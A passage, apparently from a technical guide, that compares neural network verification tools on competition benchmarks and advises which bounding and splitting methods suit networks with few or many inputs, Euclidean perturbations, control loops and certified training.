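Relaxation alone is almost enough for malware classification, where SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 properties, including counterexamples. SuperSimple also proved about four fifths as many properties as the winner on the small image classifiers, distorted digits and SoundnessBench. On most of the other benchmarks, it fell far behind.

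The number of inputs does not explain this pattern, since SuperSimple did well on some networks with thousands of inputs and poorly on several with fewer than ten. The width of the input ranges also matters. The safety certificates must hold over a controller's entire state space, whereas an image property usually covers only small changes to one image.

The zeros for the two photograph benchmarks exaggerate the difference, because the benchmarks' designers had removed every property that plain CROWN could prove. Without these benchmarks, the totals are 544 and 1,341, the first about 41% of the second. The certified-training benchmark also favours hard cases. The difference cannot be attributed to splitting alone, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming.

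### Choosing a method for the problem

For a network with few inputs, it makes sense to start with linear bounds and halve the input ranges where the result is inconclusive. Several different methods work well on such networks. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 properties, and CORA, which uses zonotopes, settled 184. Nine tools, including nnenum, which uses star sets, solved all 60 aircraft taxiing properties. But a problem with few inputs can still be hard. On a stability benchmark for a drone controller with only six inputs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties, and no other tool proved any.

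With hundreds or thousands of inputs, a gradient attack followed by alpha-CROWN is a sensible first step. If both are inconclusive, splitting nodes is usually more useful than halving pixel ranges. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, Vibecheck 125 and PyRAT 88. Joint constraints are worth trying when the diagnosis suggests that several nodes cannot reach their extremes together, but it is better to start with a few influential nodes than to constrain every group.

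When input changes are limited by Euclidean distance, competition results on box-shaped input sets are a poor guide to choosing a method. A method that keeps the ball or ellipsoid, such as SDP-CROWN or its affine-image version, is a better choice because it avoids the overestimation caused by enclosing a ball in a box. An attack helps judge the bound only if it uses the same distance limit.

Zonotopes are a good starting point for a control loop, where the set must link each command to the state that produced it. Star sets are worth the extra computation when the triangle relaxation's tighter bounds keep nodes' computed input ranges from falsely crossing zero at later steps. Simulating many trajectories gives an inner estimate of the reachable states at every step. The step where the computed set starts to grow much faster than the simulated one is a good place to look for the cause of the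 overestimate. Dividing the initial states may delay that growth.

During training, speed matters more than the tightness of any single bound, so plain intervals are often adequate, perhaps with one backward pass from the training loss. These bounds only guide training, so they do not need outward rounding. Once the weights are final, the analyst should verify the network again with a tighter method, using the same arithmetic and implementation as the deployed network.
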